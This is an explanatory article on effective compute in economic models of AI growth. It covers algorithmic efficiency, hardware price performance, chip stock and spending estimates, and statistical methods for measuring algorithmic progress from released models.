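# Effective compute in economic models of AI growth

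## What effective compute measures

Effective compute is the amount of computation available to AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a laboratory keeps the same chips but finds a training method that needs half the computation for the same result, its effective compute doubles. Economists and forecasters use the measure because it combines the number of chips, improvements in chips and improvements in algorithms into one input, which a growth model can treat much as older models treat capital.

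The unit of raw computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second or per year measures the capacity of a chip or a data centre. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which hold a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training passes examples through the network many times and adjusts the parameters after each batch, and anyone who knows the design can count the operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post, does this for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The training set held 1.2 million images, and the network went through it 90 times. Running the network on one image took 0.75 billion additions and as many multiplications, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters tripled the work. The total is a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP.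 A separate estimate, based on two graphics chips running for five to six days at a third of their rated speed, agrees to within about ten per cent.

Training compute creates a model, and inference compute runs it. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation and growth from the research institute Epoch AI (2025), treats training as a fixed cost because the owner can copy the trained parameters to any number of machines without training again. Inference is a recurring cost because each use of the model requires more computation. For a system that many people use, inference makes up most of the total cost.

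### The arithmetic

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes hardware price performance from algorithmic efficiency. Hardware price performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is the performance that a given number of operations yields. An improvement in either lets a buyer get the same performance for less money or higher performance for the same money. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

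Algorithmic efficiency, written S, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen since a reference year. If a certain test score took 10^22 FLOP of training in the reference year and takes 10^21 today, S is 10. Better training data can also reduce the compute needed, so Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithms". S usually covers both algorithms and data. OpenAI's 2020 post *AI and efficiency* compares adjusting compute for these gains to correcting dollars for inflation, because a FLOP in 2019 accomplished more than a FLOP in 2012 and adding the two without a correction is misleading.

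With Q for the compute stock, the raw capacity installed at a given time in FLOP per year, effective compute is

C = Q × S.

S equals 1 in the reference year, so C equals Q in that year, and one unit of C is one operation of the reference year's quality.

Hardware efficiency, H, is the FLOP per year that one dollar of new hardware buys. *GATE* illustrates it with the NVIDIA H100, an AI chip priced at about 30,000 dollars that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 per year. That puts H near 10^18 before the cost of buildings, networking and power. A FLOP per year of capacity costs 1/H dollars, and each such FLOP does the work of S operations in the reference year, so a unit of effective compute costs

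1/(H × S) dollars.

Because C is the product of Q and S, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and its continuous growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Yearly growth factors, by contrast, multiply. Suppose that a developer doubles its budget for new chips, that the chips deliver 1.4 times as much per dollar, and that algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The new budget then buys 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 times as much effective compute as the old one, at a unit cost 4.2 times lower. In natural logarithms, the contributions are 0.69, 0.34 and 1.10, which sum to 2.13. Algorithms supply about half of the growth, the larger budget a third and better chips the remainder. The total rise is 740%, compared with the 340% found by adding the separate percentage increases (100 + 40 + 200).

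The 8.4 figure compares one year's purchases with the previous year's. The installed stock grows by a different factor, because better chips improve only newly bought capacity, while better algorithms also run on the chips already in place. The result also depends heavily on the factor for algorithms. The newsletter's author guesses that training efficiency currently improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over that interval, the result in this example ranges from 5.6 to 140.

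### The 2020 measurement

Hernandez and Brown (2020) introduced this form of the measure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their data on image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 are now of historical interest, but later work adopted their definition and method of measurement.

They measured how much training compute different networks needed to reach the same performance. The target was the accuracy of their own AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To reach it, a network had to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They trained a series of later networks from scratch, mostly using public code with the suggested settings, and counted the compute each one used until it matched AlexNet. They calculated compute by multiplying the FLOP per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the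 number of passes. For the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, they got the training figures from its developers.

| Network | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more computation per image than AlexNet but less in total, because it needed far fewer passes over the training data. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 passes, compared with AlexNet's 90, and used about half as much computation per pass. Overall, the computation required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which corresponds to efficiency doubling every 16 months. Moore's law, under which chips improve twofold every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

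The figure of 44 depends partly on how the networks trained on their way to the target accuracy, which most developers never try to optimise. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured saving would have been a factor of 30. Lowering the later networks' learning rates more smoothly often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with little effect on final accuracy.

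Hernandez and Brown then combined their result with OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000 times between 2012 and 2018. By 2018, the compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's level had fallen by a factor of 25, so they estimated that effective training compute had grown 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million times. They charted this growth on a logarithmic scale, stacking the contributions of hardware efficiency (Moore's law), spending and the use of more chips in parallel, and algorithmic efficiency. If hardware efficiency doubled every two years, it contributed a factor of about 8 over those six years, which leaves nearly 40,000 for spending and parallelism. On the logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds of the growth in effective compute.

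Hernandez and Brown called this the more speculative part of their paper. They imagined someone in 2018 who kept the methods of 2012 and reached 2018 capabilities purely by scaling up, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning. Effective compute is the amount of compute that person would have needed. Nobody ran this experiment. The estimate is the product of a factor of 25, which came from image classifiers, and a factor of 300,000, which came from a compute trend whose largest runs included systems that play Go.

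They also thought their method understated progress. It measures savings only after some system has reached the target, so it doesn't count the advance AlexNet made by reaching it first. They guessed that such advances could reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more. They also guessed that just enlarging an earlier game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute.

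### What the product form assumes

In the formal model of Pilz and colleagues, performance is a function of compute, and that function may improve over time in any way. C = Q × S is much more restrictive because it requires the function to stay the same and allows progress only to rescale its input. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, better algorithms therefore shift the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. This relies on three assumptions.

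Effective compute uses a single number, S, for the efficiency of all algorithms, but Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency grew at different rates on different tasks. It doubled every 16 months for image classification and every six months for translation, where it rose 61-fold in three years. S is therefore an average that depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. Growth models also apply S to running AI systems, although most measurements concern training. The limited evidence gives this more support. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a classifier at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, close to the rate for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar agreement in more recent data. The price of a fixed capability fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, but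 much of that reflects cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. The part due to algorithms is close to the rate measured in training.

S also has to multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) states this condition in terms of f(C), the saving from a new training method at scale C. The new method needs C/f(C) raw FLOP to match an old method that uses C. The condition holds if f is constant, and S is then equal to f. If f rises with C, any published multiplier is correct only at the scale where someone measured it, and measured efficiency can grow from year to year without any new invention because developers train larger models. Experiments on older and newer network designs have found savings that rise with scale.

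Finally, a given C has to yield the same capability whatever mix of physical compute and efficiency produces it. A run of 10^26 FLOP with the reference year's methods and a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods 100 times as efficient should produce equally capable models. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, does not fit this condition neatly. It cuts the compute needed to match an existing model, but the newsletter points out that a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP cannot use it to surpass that model with another 10^25. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises a more general concern that the cost of scoring 50% on a test could fall every year, raising S, while the best score that any system achieves stays at 75%.

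Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores differences across scales. It defends this simplification as practical because performance follows fairly simple functions of compute over a wide range, and few other quantities predict AI progress as well once forecasters adjust compute for better software. That is a good reason to begin with C, but it gives less support to long extrapolations, where small departures from a constant S accumulate.

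### Elasticities and the production of ideas

Economic models connect effective compute to other quantities through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. If output varies as the square root of compute, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling compute multiplies output by about 1.41. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if algorithms and training compute affect capability only through their product, capability must have the same elasticity to both. Economists can then use the elasticity measured from larger training runs to estimate the effect of better algorithms, for which direct measurements are scarcer. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that algorithmic efficiency, S, is independent of scale.

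The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input or task can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of the inputs changes by one per cent. Take two equally important tasks, each performed at level 1, and raise the first to level 100:

- With perfect substitutes, output is the plain average, and it rises from 1 to 50.5.
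- With an elasticity of one, output is the square root of the product, and it rises to 10.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean, and it rises to 1.98. Even unlimited amounts of the first task would bring it no higher than 2.

When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below one, the scarcest input limits output. In C = Q × S, the elasticity between chips and algorithms is exactly one, so a large enough gain in either can make up for any shortage of the other.

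Algorithmic efficiency itself comes from research, and most models describe that research with a law that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and he modified the theory so that long-run growth depends on such things as the growth of population. Applied to algorithms, with R for research effort, the law is

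growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × R^λ.

The constant θ sets the general productivity of research. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. When λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers at a given moment less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because some of them pursue the same idea. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as S rises. If β were zero, a constant research effort would keep S growing at a constant exponential rate.

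For S to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so the decline in S^(−β) has to offset the rise in R^λ. This means that β times the growth rate of S must equal λ times the growth rate of R, so in the long run S grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the return to research, r = λ/β. A one per cent rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by r per cent. Permanently doubling research effort speeds up progress at first, but the acceleration fades as improvements become harder to find, and S settles at 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached.

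*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows how widely β can vary. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but each doubling took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. That implies a β of about 0.2. For the productivity of the whole American economy, Jones estimates a β of about 3. If λ is one, the return to research is 5 for chip density and one third for the whole economy.

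Notation differs between papers. Jones's earlier papers use φ for 1 − β, while *GATE* uses φ for β itself. Measures of research effort also differ. Jones counts researchers, *GATE* counts dollars spent on research, and other estimates include the compute that laboratories use for experiments. R grows at a different rate under each measure, so the same history of S yields a different r.

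## Records of chips, prices and spending

The hardware part of effective compute is the compute stock Q, which grows through purchases. The capacity buyers add in a year equals their spending on chips times hardware efficiency, H. A training run uses some of that capacity for a limited time. Its compute is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed they reach, times the length of the run. Chip makers rarely disclose unit sales, so most of the figures below are estimates by Epoch AI from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, and an error in one of these inputs affects every series that uses it.

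### The installed stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, counts the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, Epoch AI divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number sold. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

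Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold by allocating its reported quarterly revenue to chip models, using management's comments to investors, and dividing by an average price for each model. These prices are uncertain, with a range of $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that shipments outside China up to October 2025 included 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same shipments. There is less evidence on other designers, especially Amazon, and most 90% intervals in the database span a factor of about two.

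At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *GATE* assigns 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year to an H100, so Q is about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP per year at peak. The total counts all chips sold, including some not yet installed and any since retired. Retirements matter little so far because most of the stock shipped in the last two years.

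In January 2026 You, Somala, Edelman and Emberson, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, estimated that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). They fitted this trend to the compute sold each quarter since 2022 (summarized in Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). In October 2026 Juniewicz and You, also at Epoch AI, found slower growth, with quarterly additions rising about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

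Sales and the stock grow equally fast only if the growth rate stays constant. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth also slows, but with a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times that added in 2024. If the 2024 additions are 1 unit, the 2025 additions are 2.7 units, and the stock rose from 1.35 to 4.05 units. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to 6.75 units, the stock would end the year at 10.8 units, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. The choice of rate has large effects in a long simulation. Over five years, the stock grows about 390-fold at a rate of 3.3 times a year, but about 98-fold at 2.5 times a year.

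### Compute per dollar and spending

Epoch AI measures hardware efficiency by dividing the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money buyers spent on them, adjusted for general inflation. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the result rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. In the unit used here, H went from about 1.1 × 10^18 to 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar, counting 16-bit operations. These end points alone imply about 40% a year, so the estimated rate depends on how one fits the trend. H hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

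H also depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but the two prices include different margins. Google pays production cost plus its manufacturing partner's margin, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's much larger margin. If Nvidia cut its margin, H would rise without any technical progress. The prices cover only the chips, not servers, networks or buildings.

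Epoch AI's quarterly table makes it possible to separate spending from hardware efficiency. Adding up the quarters gives the following totals, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

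On a logarithmic scale, spending accounted for 85% of the growth in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The 3.1-fold rise in 2025 exceeds the 2.7-fold rise in H100-equivalents because the two calculations measure performance differently. Three years of data that include one change of chip generation are limited evidence of spending's long-run share of growth.

Capital spending by the large technology companies is a more current but looser indicator. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together, the companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the quarter, and a German market report, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon,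 Meta*, gives about $203 billion. Much of the gap between these two totals comes from Microsoft, at $45.2 billion in one and $39.4 billion in the other.

The large cloud companies' capital spending also pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. The German report puts Nvidia's third-quarter data-centre sales to these companies at about $60 billion, far below their total capital spending. The companies' finances may also limit further growth. According to Finance.ua, the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later.

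### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4 to 5 times a year for notable AI models since 2010. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

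Since 2024 the leading laboratories have disclosed almost no training compute. Outsiders have to infer it from the probable number of chips, their speed, an assumed utilisation and the length of the run, and an error in any of these carries through to the estimate. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and a company may well have done a larger run that outsiders cannot count. The interval from 4 to 6 describes the fit to known and estimated runs, so little can be inferred from it about runs missing from the data.

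Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute for frontier models since 2018. Each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, the chips were 1.4 times as fast, and developers ran them 1.5 times as long. Together, these factors multiplied training compute by about 3.6 a year, less than the fivefold annual trend, which starts in 2020.

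H rises more slowly than chip speed because newer chips also cost more. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that the launch price of Nvidia's top data-centre chip rose by 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025. With that price trend, the 3.6-fold growth divides roughly into factors of 2.1 for spending on chips, 1.14 for hardware efficiency and 1.5 for duration. If hardware efficiency instead grows by 49% a year, as Epoch AI found for recent purchases, its factor is 1.49 and the factor for spending falls to 1.6. The split between spending and hardware efficiency is therefore much less certain than the total.

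Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate for long. If a 100-day run grew 1.5-fold each year, it would last more than two years after five years of growth, and by then a developer could do better by starting later with newer chips. Training compute also cannot outgrow the stock of chips indefinitely. The Grok 4 run used about one nine-hundredth of the compute that 15 million H100s could provide in a year at peak. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, a single run would need the whole stock in about ten years.

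### What peak speed leaves out

All these figures count the operations a chip could perform under ideal conditions, in a stated number format. Chips can represent a number with 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less circuitry and memory, and halving the length usually doubles the peak speed. The 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP per year above would therefore be about 9 × 10^29 in 8-bit operations. The trend also depends on the format. By Heffernan's account, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak speed doubles every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI's price series reduces this dependence on format by multiplying operations by their length in bits.

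Memory speed matters most when a model is in use. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored text of the conversation, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle if the memory is slow. Large models also run on many chips that exchange intermediate results, so a slow network leaves chips idle too. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that remains after such delays. The AlexNet estimate in the previous section assumed a utilisation of one third.

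Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026 as part of Epoch AI's *AI chips* research, is meant to account for memory and communication. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the standard workload as 262,000 tokens of text already in memory and about 1,000 new ones per request. By this measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 5.1, while their peak 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips made up half of peak performance but about 73% of capacity for this workload.

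The choice of unit also changes estimates of algorithmic progress. If an economist measured Q in peak operations and attributed every other gain in AI services to S, the estimate would count that year's additional hardware gain, a factor of about 1.8, as algorithmic progress.

The index is calculated from chip specifications and does not account for the maturity of software. When Epoch AI tested the GB300, a Blackwell chip, with the model Kimi K3, throughput was about half the predicted figure. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected, but if software for the newest chips is less mature, the estimated growth rate of 4.6 is too high. The 90% interval reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, not this possibility. The measured year also included an unusually large improvement between chip generations. By the index, a GB300 has eight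 times the capacity of an H200, a late Hopper chip, while the next generation should have only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

### Hedonic price indices

Statisticians met the same difficulty with ordinary computers. A new machine may cost as much as last year's while being faster and holding more memory, so an index that follows the sticker price would miss the improvement. A hedonic price index adjusts for this by estimating what buyers pay for each characteristic. In a common version, a statistician collects the prices and specifications of many models over several years and fits the equation

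ln(price) = a_t + b₁ ln(speed) + b₂ ln(memory) + b₃ ln(bandwidth) + error.

The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the percentage differences in price associated with one per cent more of each characteristic. The term a_t varies by year and captures the price of a machine with unchanged specifications. If a_t falls by 0.3, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 26%.

Counting FLOP per dollar is a special case of the hedonic method. If speed is the only characteristic and b₁ equals one, a_t is the logarithm of the price of a unit of speed, so the hedonic index falls as fast as H rises. Otherwise the two differ. If b₁ is 0.7, for example, a chip that is twice as fast at the same price counts as 38% cheaper, whereas counting FLOP per dollar makes it 50% cheaper.

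The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000 and, at Nvidia's usual margin, would add about $4,000 to the price. If the price rises from $25,000 to $29,000, FLOP per dollar falls by 14%, even though the chip is better for many users. A hedonic equation that valued the extra memory at $4,000 would show no change in the quality-adjusted price.

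The separate coefficients in a hedonic index are hard to estimate because new chips tend to improve in every respect at once. In a shortage, or when one seller dominates, prices also reflect market power as well as usefulness. The index has no natural unit to multiply by S, whereas FLOP match the way researchers measure training. If a model uses official figures for real computer investment that have already been adjusted with a hedonic index, multiplying them by H counts hardware progress twice.

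Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measure the stock of computing capital in FLOP per second rather than money. They argue that a unit directly relevant to production is more defensible. They multiply each year's American investment in computing by the FLOP per second that a dollar buys, add up the results and subtract depreciation. The enormous growth of this stock comes almost entirely from the falling price of computation, because investment changes far less. For AI chips since 2023, however, spending has been a major source of growth. Their method misses this shift because it assumes that AI takes a constant share of all computing. They acknowledge this problem, noting that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

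### How owners divide the stock

Companies use only part of the chip stock to train models, and a smaller part to produce the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases its finding on new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Before a final run, companies use compute to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic training data, and develop models they never release. Epoch AI had earlier found, similarly, that research and experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

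Epoch AI uses press reports about Anthropic's 2025 finances to estimate how compute is divided between development and serving users. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI takes to mean all development compute. Revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40% imply another $2.7 billion for inference, so development took about 60% of the total. The estimate relies on projections from late in the year and treats the whole cost of providing the service as compute. The 60% is also a share of spending, which matches the share of FLOP only if both uses run on the same kind of chip at the same price.

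Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's stock of AI chips, so one developer's budget is a poor guide to the total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. Epoch AI estimated this indirectly, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, by converting the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres into computing power using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. Heffernan projects that inference will take roughly two thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

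Growth models need these shares because each use enters a different equation. Final runs determine what the best model can do, experiments help to raise S, and inference limits how many copies can work at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs, and lists the split of laboratories' research spending as one of the largest unknowns. A model that assigned all of Q to research would include chips that serve customers, and one that counted only final runs would omit most of the compute that laboratories use for development.

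## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress from released models

Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency, S, from sales records, so they infer its growth from released models. For each model they need an estimate of training compute, a measure of capability and a release date. Suitable data are scarce because leading developers rarely disclose training compute, and a test stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly full marks. Anson Ho surveyed these studies for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 and found that their uncertainty ranges together span annual growth in S by a factor of about 1.1 to 300.

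### The fixed-score method

The simpler method follows one level of capability over time. A researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and keeps each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that did. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates, and its slope gives the yearly rate.

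Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP reaches a score of 50 in January 2024. Another model reaches the same score with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in July 2024, and a third does so with 5 × 10^23 FLOP in July 2025. A January 2025 model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP is excluded because it did not set a new record for least compute. The best-fitting line through the base-10 logarithms of the three records falls by 0.87 a year, so the compute needed falls 7.5-fold a year. If the July 2025 model actually used 10^24 FLOP, twice the estimate, the compute needed falls only 4.5-fold a year.

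Most real lines are also based on only a few models, and short gaps between releases can produce absurdly high rates of progress. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this implies that the compute needed for a given performance falls fivefold a month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

The estimate also depends on the target score, an objection Epoch AI raised to Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet. If the target is easy, developers can reach it with old designs by adding a little compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. If it is hard, an old design might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, and almost all the progress is attributed to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same sensitivity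 when the method is applied to three older language models. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months (a factor of 1.7 per year), compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1 per year) and every 6.9 months for Gopher (3.3 per year).

### The joint model

The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models at once. In its simplest form the equation is

capability = k × ln(F) + b,

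where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute, and S grows by that factor.

Suppose a family of models that share the same methods gains 0.4 units of capability for every tenfold increase in compute. Then k is 0.4 / ln(10) = 0.174. If one year's best model scores 0.54 units higher than the previous year's best and used four times as much compute, the extra compute accounts for 0.174 × ln(4) = 0.24 units of the gain. The remaining 0.30 units are attributed to b, which means S has risen by a factor of e^(0.30/0.174), or 5.6.

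If a tenfold increase in compute had added only 0.28 units, k would be 0.122 and the estimated rise in S from the same two models would be 21-fold. A lower k has this large effect because it attributes more of the gain to algorithms and also makes each unit of that gain equivalent to more compute.

Estimating k is difficult because newer models tend to use more compute. If every developer used exactly five times as much compute each year, many different ways of dividing progress between compute and algorithms would fit the data equally well. Researchers have to estimate k from models that differ in compute but not in methods, or rely on the form of the equation to separate the two effects.

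### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, but growth models still use its figure of about three times a year. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, of which 231 came with the information they needed. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The measure of capability was loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, on Wikipedia articles and on another standard collection of text, the Penn Treebank. They assumed that progress multiplies a model's parameters, N, and its training data, D, by factors that grow at constant rates:

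loss = A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^a + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^d,

where t is the number of years since a reference date. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models that they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, a year of progress lowers the data term by about 3.6%, and the exponent d is 0.040. A year of progress is therefore worth 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 logarithmic units of extra data, or 2.5 times as much data. For parameters, the same calculation gives only 0.06. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to 0.96, or 2.6 times a year.

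They then refitted the equation to random resamples of the data. In the median estimate, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% interval for the yearly factor was 1.8 to 6.3, which Epoch AI later recalculated with updated data as 1.5 to 64. The median rate implies a 22,000-fold rise in S from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold saving in their data.

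*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI systems, into one scale, because few benchmarks are long-lived. It uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its equation gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The scale has no natural unit, but the best models improved by about 0.55 a year, close to the gap of about 0.56 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

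To find k, they used three families of LLaMA models from Meta, each of which shares one set of methods and data.

| Family | k | Rise in b per year | Growth in S per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7 to 50 |

With the average k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297, S grows about sixfold a year. With compute held constant, better algorithms and data would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the observed rise. The range from 1 to 50 comes largely from k. Ho and colleagues could not explain why k was so much lower for LLaMA 3.1, and they trusted that family less but had no strong reason to drop it. As a check, they also ran the fixed-score method, which gave rates from 2 to 400 times a year depending on the capability level, with a median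 of about 10.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher applied the fixed-score method to models released between 2023 and 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median rate across capability levels was 16 times a year. A weighted average of the logarithmic rates, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave 57 times a year, which he rounded to 60.

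Much of the difference between these two results comes from one capability level, an index score of 45, where the records run only from February to September 2025 and imply a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Excluding that level lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. After taking other studies into account, Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

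A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high rates. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable because the results varied widely between levels. Even so, the critic forecast that the least compute needed for an index score of 65 would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

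Ho's guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, covers all training, including the later stages that most studies record poorly. The guess is informed by the studies and by individual comparisons. In one comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

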